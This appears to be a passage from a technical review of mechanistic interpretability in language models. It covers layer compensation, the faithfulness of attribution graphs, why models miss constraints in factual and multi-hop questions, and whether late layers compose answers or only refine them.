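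A layer can also counteract the one before it without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, partly reverse what the previous layer wrote, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. Doubling a layer's output strengthened the next layer's reversal, while removing the output often led the next layer to write something similar to what was removed. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so results on compensation in GPT-2 may not carry over fully to newer models.

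It is harder to predict which components will compensate. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with separately measured repair in twelve cases. The correlation was positive in eleven, but averaged only 0.12. They also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family on repeated text. The heads they selected completed the circuit better than random heads in all eight models, but did better than other heads with the same role in only five.

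If researchers remove a "say Obama" group and the answer stays the same, the group may still have contributed to it, because later components can compensate for the loss. Researchers can measure the group's contribution before this compensation by repeating the test with later components held at their original outputs.

### Mechanistic faithfulness

A successful intervention supports one path in an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole by making the same change in it and in the original model. Mechanistic faithfulness is how similarly the two models respond.

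One layer after the intervention, the two resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the changes had the same length, the difference in direction alone would produce an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. Over later layers, their directions diverged gradually and their sizes diverged much more severely, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that the errors in size come from freezing normalisation, because normalisation in the original model would rescale the altered state.

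Standard transcoders were about as faithful in direction as cross-layer transcoders. They had a smaller squared error one layer later, but their errors accumulated slightly faster in the largest versions. The shorter paths in a cross-layer graph may therefore limit this accumulation.

Predictions about individual features were more accurate. On 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. The researchers applied each ablation over the source feature's layer and the next two, so some of this agreement probably comes from direct effects that the method nearly guarantees. Case studies are also easier to confirm than the whole model, because researchers usually change several features at once and check only whether other groups of features become stronger or weaker.

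The need for interventions stronger than setting features to zero is another sign that the graphs are incomplete. Suppose that a "say Obama" feature has a threshold of 2 and receives a total input of 5, of which 2 comes from the date features in the graph and 3 from sources the graph misses. Setting the date features to zero leaves 3, so "say Obama" stays active. Reversing them changes their contribution to −2, which lowers the total to 1 and makes "say Obama" inactive. The reversal shows that the date features contribute, but "say Obama" must also have other inputs, since it stays active when the date features are set to zero.

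In the acronym example, reversing the single feature that promotes an A in the second position barely affected the logit of "DAG", but setting it to −5 times its normal activity had a clear effect. The swap from opposite to synonym in Claude 3.5 Haiku also needed an unusually strong intervention. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the graph is right about the features' roles.

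Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the next layer may cancel part of an amplified feature, so a stronger change is needed to overcome the correction. They found that the correction began to weaken when they amplified a layer's output to more than twice its normal size, but they did not test this explanation on individual features. If they are right, the graphs are missing a correction, either in addition to or instead of other sources of the same information. With a complete account, researchers could predict how strong an intervention has to be. They currently find the necessary strength largely by trial and error.

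## When a constraint is missed

If a model completes "The president of the United States in 2014 was" with "George W. Bush", it gets the role and country right but misses the date. At least three failures could produce this answer. Information about the date might never reach the final position. It might get there but add too little to Obama's logit to overcome Bush's prior. Or it might arrive too late for the layers that would have used it.

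### Telling the failures apart

Researchers can start by blocking all later positions' attention to the year's tokens and measuring logit(Obama) − logit(Bush). If the model's prior for Bush outweighed the year, the difference falls further, because the year was raising Obama's logit relative to Bush's. If information about the year never reached the final position, or reached it too late to affect the answer, the difference hardly changes. A classifier trained to read the year from the vector at the final position can then show whether the year is missing at every layer or appears only in late ones.

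Back-patching provides another test. It copies a vector from a late layer into an earlier layer at the same position and runs the model onwards from there, which gives a date that arrived late a second chance to affect the answer. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Failure | Logit difference | With the year blocked | Year readable at the final position | Back-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
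| Date never arrives | −3 | −3 | At no layer | Should not help |
| Date is outweighed | −1 | −3 | From the middle layers | May not help |
| Date arrives too late | −3 | −3 | Only in late layers | Should help |

Splitting attention outputs by source token, as Yan and Jia did, would not be enough, because the year may not favour any answer until an MLP layer acts on it. A fourth possibility is that the year is readable in the middle layers but blocking it changes nothing, in which case the later layers may lack a feature that combines the date with the role. These tests are informative only if the model knows the fact, so researchers first need to check by asking for it in a simpler way.

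### Attention to the words that state a constraint

*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), an early study of factual errors, treats a question as a set of constraints. Each constraint consists of the words that state it and a test that an answer passes or fails. An answer is wrong if it fails any test.

The researchers built ten datasets, with over 40,000 prompts in total, for the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In seven datasets, each prompt has one constraint, such as the name of a basketball player whose birth year the model has to give. Prompts in the other three have two constraints and ask for a book from a given period by a given author, a Nobel laureate born in a given city, or a word with given first and last letters.

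For each prompt, they measured how much attention heads copied from the constraint's tokens to the final position. On the birth-year questions, the models were more accurate when the heads copied more. The researchers then trained a simple classifier, SAT Probe, to predict whether an answer meets a constraint:

P(constraint met) = σ(w · A + b)

A contains the attention weights from the final position to the constraint in every head and layer, w and b are learned parameters, and σ converts the result into a probability. For two constraints, the method multiplies the two probabilities.

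They compared the probe with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave its own answer. The score in the table is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher rating than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. These are some of the results for the 70-billion-parameter model:

| Question | Constraints | Attention probe | Confidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's year of birth | 1 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
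| Film's director | 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Person's mother tongue | 1 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Book by author and period | 2 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Nobel laureate by birthplace | 2 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Word by first and last letter | 2 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Overall, the probe was about as good as confidence, and combining the two usually worked best. Unlike confidence, the probe can also rate each constraint separately, which is useful because many wrong answers are partly right. The largest model's answers had the correct first letter 85% of the time but the correct last letter only 32% of the time, so at least 53% of them met the first constraint and missed the second.

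These success rates can't show whether the two constraints fail independently. For all three models on all three two-constraint datasets, the paper lists a higher success rate for meeting both constraints than for meeting the harder one, which is impossible if the figures describe the same answers.

It is also unclear whether low attention marks a constraint that the model missed or a fact that it never learned. Models know more about popular people, and in the basketball data, attention correlated with a player's popularity (rank correlation of at least 0.65). The probe predicted errors better than popularity did, but popularity was measured only by the number of site links on a Wikidata page. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not change the attention to see whether the answers improved, and they found some errors even when the model attended to the constraint.

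Later evidence is mixed. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, added either a correct or an incorrect answer to 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport rules and ran them through seven models from 2023 and 2024. The share of attention on the constraint's words averaged 0.60–0.65 with the correct answer and 0.42–0.46 with the incorrect one. However, Marín measured attention from the added answer, so the difference may depend on which answer he added, and it can't explain why a model would choose that answer.

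*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for seven models given maths problems with extra instructions. Attention to the instructions was higher in failed answers than in successful ones, perhaps because the instructions interfered with the reasoning. The amount of attention is therefore not a reliable sign that a model has used a constraint. Neither paper tests the 2023 probe on factual questions in models from 2025 or 2026, so its accuracy is best treated as a result about Llama 2.

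### Constraints that lose to a stronger cue

Newer models still miss constraints that the prompt states outright. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes 500 everyday questions, each with two options, in which a physical or procedural constraint rules out the more obvious one. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. At least one of the four models failed on 42% of the questions.

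In another test from the same paper, models sometimes chose the wrong scientist when given two, even though they answered correctly about each one separately. Adding full profiles of both to the prompt nearly eliminated these errors. The models could therefore recall the facts but did not always use them when choosing between the two scientists.

The paper attributes the everyday errors to a salient cue that outweighs the constraint. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the answers alone whether the constraint was outweighed or never reached the final position.

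Two-step questions provide more direct evidence. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), Yu and co-workers found in 2025 that errors often occur when late layers strengthen the intermediate entity so much that its logit exceeds the correct answer's. For example, a model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" might answer "John Lennon" instead of "Yoko Ono". Here the information has arrived, but the model gives the result of the first step as its final answer.

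### A familiar name without the fact

A model can also give a wrong answer because it hasn't learned a right one. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. It replied that it could find no record of him. When they gave it the same question as plain text to complete, without the chat format, it answered "Pickleball".

In the chat version, "can't answer" features are active by default because they get input from features that are active in almost any conversation. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan played, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both the "can't answer" and the unfamiliar-name features, so the model can answer "Basketball".

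Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them on the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

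The researchers also asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors.

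The wrong answer meets several constraints, since it is a real paper in Karpathy's field, but it misses the constraint that Karpathy wrote it. The suppressing features seem to respond to a familiar name, whereas a correct answer depends on a particular fact about the person. In effect, they pool everything the model knows about Karpathy, when they would need to detect a combination of Karpathy and his papers. This interpretation relies on a single case.

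Other work supports the distinction between recognising a name and knowing the fact. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find directions that show whether a model recognises an athlete or a film. Changing these directions affected the model's behaviour. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports similar features in layers 4–10 of that model. Steering them also worked in Arabic, where the steered model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

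### Intermediate answers that come too late

The spouse question about "Imagine" comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024). A model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, before finding his spouse, so Lennon is the bridge entity between the two facts. The researchers built 82,020 such questions and tested six Llama and Pythia models. They removed questions that a model could answer without the song's name or without the word "performer", since these allow shortcuts. Then, among questions where the model knew both facts separately, they compared correct answers with errors.

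To find the bridge entity, they used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a separate prompt asking the model to describe what the vector represents. They also looked for the first layers where important information moved from the end of the first step ("Imagine") to the final position, mainly by blocking attention. The averages were:

| Model | Layers | Bridge appears: correct | Bridge appears: wrong | Information moves: correct | Information moves: wrong |
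|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 15.5 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 11.2 | 9.3 |

Llama 3 8B fits the idea of late resolution well. When its answers are wrong, information leaves the first position in layer 7.5 on average, but the bridge entity, such as Lennon, doesn't appear there until layer 11.9. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B show the same reversal, but the other three models don't, and in two of those the bridge entity appears slightly earlier in wrong answers than in correct ones. The test for when information moves also differed between correct and wrong answers. For correct answers, blocking attention counted only if the model lost the right answer, while for wrong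 answers any change in the text counted. This looser test could make information seem to move earlier in wrong answers.

Back-patching gives stronger support. It corrected 32–66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. But an answer counted as corrected if back-patching worked for at least one pair of layers, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some corrections may be luck. In the Llama models, back-patching worked slightly more often at the final position than at the end of the first step. Much of the problem may therefore lie in the second step.

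Later work on small networks explains why the second step can fail. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own but only some of them in two-step questions. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact was among those used in two-step training, but consistently failed otherwise.

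The bridge entity had formed by layer 5. For single facts, the answer had also formed by then, and the remaining layers only converted it into an output, a step that a linear map could reproduce almost perfectly. Learning single facts therefore didn't require these layers to look up another fact from a bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues trained these upper layers on the missing facts in the form of internal vectors, which substantially improved the failing cases. A looped design that runs the same layers twice also improved these cases substantially.

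A bridge entity thus appears "too late" only if the later layers lack the fact the model needs next. Back-patching moves the entity to earlier layers that hold the fact, while extra training adds the fact to later layers. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) proposes a related cause, that a small model may not learn that an entity it produces is the same as that entity when given as input. Adding training examples that map each entity to itself restored two-step answers.

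In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) question whether models resolve the steps in order. They used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps. When Llama 3 8B answered four-step questions correctly, the final answer was readable at the final position from layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity was readable at the subject only from layer 5.6. They suggest that early layers recall many possible answers and that later attention layers select among them. They attribute failures to weak recall or selection.

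They found no such reversal on two-step questions, so their result doesn't contradict the order Biran and colleagues observed. An answer that appears in layer 4 may also be little more than a guess from associated words. But the reversal makes late resolution less convincing as a general explanation for errors on longer questions.

### How accuracy changes with more constraints

The counts in *Layer-Order Inversion* also show how accuracy falls with the number of steps. Among questions for which the model knew every single fact, it answered the full question correctly in these proportions:

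| Steps | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 59% |
| 3 | 27% | 41% |
| 4 | 19% | 41% |

The role, the country and the date in the presidential prompt all apply at once, unlike the steps in a chain, which depend on one another. *ComplexIF* (2026) tests constraints that apply at once, though they are instructions about a response, not facts. As the number of constraints rises, the share that models satisfy stays roughly flat, at 33–40% for constraints that a program can check and 84–93% for items on a grading rubric, but the chance of satisfying all of them shrinks roughly multiplicatively.

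If a model meets each of n constraints with probability p, and failures are independent, it meets them all with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.9, that is 73% for three constraints, 59% for five and 35% for ten. The success rate per constraint stays flat as constraints are added, which suggests that adding one does not make the others much harder to follow. Models also met constraints from the first turn of a conversation as often as recent ones, at least in conversations of four to ten turns.

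Factual questions need not follow this formula, because one answer has to meet every constraint. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the Llama 2 models did worse on the word questions when fewer words met both letter constraints. In *LiveSearchBench* (2025), which tests answers that draw on retrieved documents, accuracy is also usually lower on questions with several constraints or steps than on single-fact questions.

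However, single-fact questions were sometimes harder than questions with several constraints. Many of the single-fact questions concerned rare or new entities, and the extra details in the other questions helped the search find the right entity. An extra constraint could also help within a model that adds up evidence. For example, mentioning the Nobel Peace Prize in the presidential prompt should raise Obama's logit relative to Bush's, which would make the date less critical.

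## How much composition happens in the last layers

On the presidential prompt, a model's last layers could combine the role, the country and the date into something no earlier layer had computed, or they could refine the scores of candidates that earlier layers had already found. Studies of whole layers mostly suggest refinement, but several case studies of single features place an important combining step late in the network.

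### Four stages of processing

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, but deleting or swapping middle layers did little damage. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, so their exact order seems to matter little.

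From these and other tests, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages. The model first joins fragments into words and names. It then builds features, making little progress towards a prediction. From about halfway, it turns those features into candidate words, and at the end it removes features that only add noise. They warned that the boundaries are fuzzy and that the stages describe averages. Particular kinds of processing, such as factual recall, probably differ from the average. A model could therefore go through all four stages on ordinary text and still join a role to a date in a late layer.

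### What later layers depend on

The main case against late composition comes from *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025). Most of its experiments run Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten randomly chosen school maths problems. Others use the 8B and 405B versions and three Qwen 3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

To measure how much one layer depends on another, the researchers ran a prompt normally and recorded what each layer added to the residual stream. They then ran it again with one layer skipped. If a later layer adds the vector c in the first run and c′ in the second, its dependence on the skipped layer is

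‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

If c has length 10 and the skip changes it by a vector of length 2, the dependence is 0.2. The researchers took the highest value over all tokens and prompts, because a model might need some layers only rarely.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' contributions much more than skipping one in the second half did. Yet the layers in the second half were just as important for the prediction at the current token. They seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Apart from a few layers at the very top, skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, so these layers do not seem to produce intermediate results that later tokens reuse.

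Other measures change at about the same depth. Layers in the first half tend to write against the direction of the residual stream, which suggests that they erase information. Layers in the second half tend to strengthen what is already there. The logit lens computes word scores from intermediate layers, as Geva and colleagues did, and its predictions start to approach the model's final prediction around the middle.

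The skipping experiment by Csordás and colleagues is good evidence against long chains of composition in the second half of the model, but not against a single step. They conclude that the second half does not build further on intermediate results from earlier layers, but the experiment only supports the claim that late layers depend little on one another. Late layers can still depend on the first half, and a single MLP layer can combine two features that are already in the residual stream. For example, a neuron in layer 60 could respond only when "president" and "2014" are both present, then raise the logit of "Obama" directly. Skipping layer 60 would then change the prediction but hardly affect the layers after it, which is the pattern the researchers found.

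The contrast between the halves may also be partly mechanical. The residual stream vector gets longer with depth, so removing one late layer's output hardly changes the direction of the vector that later layers receive. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers in the first two-thirds of Llama 3 often partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. Skipping an early layer would then change the next layer's output even if the next layer was only correcting the skipped one.

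Csordás and colleagues also asked whether a deeper model computes anything that a shallower one doesn't. They trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model did the same work in smaller steps. They compared only one pair of models this way, and a map that fits well on average could still miss a few new features. Depth still seems to help, since the deeper models among 132 open models scored higher even after the researchers accounted for width.

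### Whether harder questions use more layers

A model that solves a problem step by step should need more layers for a problem with more steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, which is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's importance e:

d = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)

In a three-layer model with importances of 3, 2 and 1, the score is 10/6 ≈ 1.7. Reversing the importances raises it to 14/6 ≈ 2.3. The researchers used 20 maths problems at each difficulty level, and 20 questions for each number of steps in MQuAKE, whose factual questions require several facts in sequence. The score did not rise with difficulty or the number of steps.

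Another experiment tested how deep into the network a model uses each token by replacing the token's vector with an uninformative average at different layers. On an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network. If the model had worked through the steps in order, the tokens for later steps should have mattered until deeper layers than those for earlier steps. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear.

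The depth score counts only a layer's effects on later tokens. If a late layer combined the role and the date at "was" to produce "Obama", the score would therefore leave out the step that determined the answer.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They found that larger models start refining at about the same relative depth as smaller ones. Versions that had learned to write out long chains of reasoning did not use more of their depth for each token, and neither did models working on harder tasks. But the depth at which refinement starts depends heavily on the measure. For the 32-billion-parameter base model, it was:

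| Sign that refinement has started | Sentence completion | School maths | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers begin to strengthen the stream's direction | 69% | 73% | 73% |
| Gap to the final prediction falls below half its maximum | 95% | 91% | 94% |
| Overlap with the final top five words exceeds 30% | 97% | 94% | 95% |

By the last two measures, which use the logit lens, the model's prediction hardly resembles its final one until the last tenth of the network. Either the prediction forms very late or the lens can't detect it earlier. The figures do not show that the model has its candidates by the halfway point and then adjusts them in the remaining layers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their lens measures are unstable. For one small reasoning model, the measured depth was 75% on sentence completion and 7% on school maths.

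Both studies average over all the tokens of an answer, many of which are easy to predict. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* by using questions with one-token answers. Each prompt is a short family story that ends with a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model has to work out the next word, "daughter", from a chain of two to ten relationships. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families.

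In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. They also answered poorly at every length, so they may not have been doing the longer computation.

Curth and colleagues then used patching to find when information about one relationship in the story reached the final position. With longer chains, the models generally used more layers to combine the information, mainly because they started earlier. Models can therefore use more layers on harder questions without using more of the last layers.

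Training also affects how models use their depth. When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, the models used their depth more adaptively, especially if the training did not have to preserve their general language ability. Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used deeper layers for later steps, but fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic had only a marginal effect. The architecture evidently allows models to process harder problems in deeper layers, even if ordinary pretraining does little to produce this behavior.

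The last layers sometimes made answers worse. In almost all of Curth and colleagues' models, words for family relations lost probability in the layers near the end. Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first in up to 50% of ten-step stories at an intermediate layer, but in only 10% at the final layer, where it often ranked a blank higher. The researchers suspect this was partly because they did not use the chat format the model was trained on. If so, its last layers were overriding an answer to fit an expected format, rather than composing or refining one.

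### Early guesses and late choices

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) describe the process as "guess, then refine". They read intermediate layers with a tuned lens, which, unlike the logit lens, applies a separately trained linear map at each layer. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top guess was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the final prediction. About 80% of these early guesses changed by the last layer.

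These guesses may reflect the lens more than the model. A lens trained to match the final output will favour common words if the layer gives it little other information. Gupta and colleagues trained versions of the lens that learned much less from common tokens, and common words still dominated the guesses. That rules out one bias, but it doesn't show that later layers use the guesses.

Their results on facts are more relevant to the presidential prompt. One-token answers first appeared around layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. For answers of two or three tokens, such as "New York City", the first token appeared around layer 25 in both models. Later tokens appeared in earlier layers. In Pythia, the tokens of a three-token answer appeared around layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively. Choosing which answer to start writing therefore continues well into the second half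 of the layers, and "refinement" in this sense includes finding the answer.

On multiple-choice questions, the valid options reached the top of the ranking by the middle layers, and the later layers determined which one ranked first. Gupta and colleagues checked this without the lens by copying the vector at the final position of a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter after an early patch, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one. This is good evidence that the type of answer is already fixed by the later layers, but it doesn't show how the model chooses between the options. Attention heads might copy a choice that the model had already made at the correct option's token.

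Liu and colleagues' account of multi-step questions also includes late selection. At the final position of Llama 3 8B, the answer to a two-step question was readable from layer 10.1 on average, before the bridge entity at layer 11.8. This order fits late selection better than a strict sequence of steps. In GPT-J, though, the bridge entity came first, at layer 7.8 compared with 8.4 for the answer.

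The last layers can work by selection alone only if earlier layers have already computed the information that determines the choice. To choose between Putin and Medvedev, for example, a model has to combine the political office with the year. If earlier layers have already done this, a late head can copy the result without composing anything; otherwise, the layer that selects the name must also combine the two.

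### When fragments and features come together

In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) tested composition by merging tokens inside the model. At a chosen layer, they replaced the vectors for all the fragments of a word, or all the words of a phrase, with a single vector, such as their average. If the model had already turned the fragments into a stable unit, the merge should do little harm.

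They used models with up to 8 billion parameters and kept only questions that a model originally answered correctly. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after they averaged the fragments of each word in a task that asks for a term from its definition:

| Model | Near the start | 25% of depth | 75% of depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
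| Qwen 3B | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |

Merging phrases was particularly harmful when the task was to give a synonym or a more general term. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models spread composition over many layers instead of completing it at one depth. They suggest that training rewards a model for keeping information about separate tokens available and integrating it later.

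Their controls give this conclusion some support. In a fine-tuned Llama 3 3B, accuracy was 39% after merging random groups of tokens at 25% of depth, compared with 69% after merging real words. At 75% of depth, the figures were 77% and 85%, so word boundaries matter, but less in later layers. But when the researchers copied the merged vector back into every original position to keep the prompt's length the same, accuracy in that model fell to 3–5%. Unnatural states clearly hurt the models' performance, so some of the damage from merging may have nothing to do with composition.

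Late merges would also have a small effect if the model had already copied the relevant information to the final position, so this result is weak evidence about what the model then does there. Joining the fragments of a word is a different task from joining a role to a date, so the study bears only indirectly on how a model combines constraints.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, followed features through the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. They used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. For each feature in the stream, they found the feature with the most similar direction in the previous layer's stream, and did the same for the current layer's attention and MLP outputs. Then they checked which of these matches were active on the same token:

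- If only the match in the previous stream was active, the feature had probably persisted.
- If only a match in the attention or MLP output was active, that layer had probably created the feature.
- If matches of both kinds were active, the layer had probably changed an existing feature.

On web text, children's stories, maths and Python code, the origins of features were often unclear in the first few layers. From about layer 16, the share of features that had persisted from earlier layers began to rise. The share that came only from an MLP rose briefly around layer 18 and then fell. The last third of the network therefore appears to create fewer features, but it still creates some.

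Laptev and colleagues tested the matches by removing a feature's predecessor from the model's state. The later feature switched off more often when they removed the closest match than when they removed a random one of the five closest, so similar directions indicate a causal link.

However, matching features by direction can make a newly composed feature look like an old one that persisted. Suppose that a feature for "secretary of state in 1820" is an equal mixture of three perpendicular directions, one for the role, one for the date and a new one that points to Adams. Its cosine similarity with the role direction is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, which could easily be the closest match in the previous layer. The method would then treat it as an old feature that had persisted or changed, even though the layer had just computed something new. The study also sampled tokens at random, so few of them would have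 been at the end of a question with several constraints.

### Reconciling the averages with the case studies

Part of the disagreement comes from treating "the second half" and "the last layers" as the same thing. The features that assemble "DAG" begin at layer 13 of 18, and GPT-J mainly adds its two numbers in layers 14–18 of 28. Both examples contradict the claim that the second half composes nothing, but the last few layers could still do little besides refinement.

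An attention head can copy a result, such as "Tokyo", from an earlier token without computing it. This kind of routing could explain the late entity onset in Agarwal's experiments, because the late vectors may already have contained the finished answer.

Routing can't explain everything, though. In Niwa and colleagues' experiments, year information copied directly to the final position didn't favour any answer until MLP layers in the upper part of the network acted on it. If copying were enough, those MLP layers would not have been needed, so this is probably the best evidence that models combine a date with other information late in the network.

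Averages may also hide steps of this kind. Suppose a layer's output contains 100 perpendicular features of equal strength. Removing one changes the output by only 10% of its length (1/√100), even if that feature decides between "Obama" and "Bush". Taking the maximum over prompts, as Csordás and colleagues did, helps find layers that matter only occasionally, but not features that are a small part of a layer's output. When they removed one layer's output from the input of a single later layer, leaving everything else unchanged, a few pairs of layers stood out, including some whose layers were far apart. These pairs would be a good place to look for late composition.

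They also say they know of no case where a model uses a mechanism sometimes to produce an answer and sometimes as a step towards a more complex one. The features for 4 + 5 in Claude 3.5 Haiku come close because they serve both purposes, but the published graphs don't show whether the second step happens late.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Csordás and colleagues saw the same division into halves in Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues found a fairly stable ratio in Qwen 2.5. Curth and colleagues found more adaptive use of depth in some larger models, but the larger models in that study were also more likely to be able to do the task.

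The model's family may matter more. Qwen 2.5 settles on its answers late in three studies. It has the latest entity onset in Agarwal's tests, and Curth and colleagues found that its predictions became readable later than those of any other family. In the 32-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues studied, the top words changed until near the end. Qwen 3 32B is also unusual, in that its early layers seem to gather information at each token independently, and the model starts to integrate information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64. A conclusion drawn from Llama may therefore not hold for Qwen.

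### How the dictionary changes the apparent depth

Studies that skip or delete layers work on the original model, while feature graphs also depend on the kind of dictionary used to build them. Suppose the MLP in layer 20 first computes "Obama" and adds 1 to its logit, the MLPs in layers 21, 22 and 23 each add 1 more by strengthening the same direction, and layer 24 adds nothing.

| Dictionary | What it would show | Share of the 4 logits assigned to layers after 20 |
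|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream | An "Obama" feature in each of layers 20–24 | Not measured |
| Single-layer transcoders | An "Obama" feature in each of layers 20–23 | 75% |
| Cross-layer transcoder | One "Obama" feature in layer 20 | 0% |

The autoencoders describe what the stream contains, so they show the feature in layer 24 even though that layer did nothing. Because the stream carries information forward by default, this makes persistence look common in studies such as that of Laptev and colleagues. Single-layer transcoders show three late features that could be mistaken for further steps of reasoning, although the model worked out the answer only once. A cross-layer transcoder merges the repeated work into one feature, as it did with the chain of Copenhagen features. That count is closer to the number of distinct steps, but it hides the work done in layers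 21–23.

The problem is worse if a late layer does more than repeat an earlier result. If layer 22 strengthened "Obama" only when the date matched, a cross-layer transcoder might still assign that output to the feature in layer 20, provided the two were usually active together in training. The graph would then omit a composition that happens in layer 22. Single-layer transcoders would at least show a separate feature in layer 22, whose inputs a researcher could examine.

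A late feature is therefore stronger evidence in a cross-layer graph, where the training penalty favours early features, than in a single-layer one. For the same reason, the absence of late features is weaker evidence in a cross-layer graph, and means little there. For the presidential prompt, a researcher could build both graphs and then, in the original model, replace the date information entering one late MLP at "was" with the date information from the 2004 prompt. If the MLP's support for "Obama" depends on the date only when the role is also present, that layer is combining the two. If its support stays the same whatever the date and the role, it is only strengthening an answer produced by an earlier layer.
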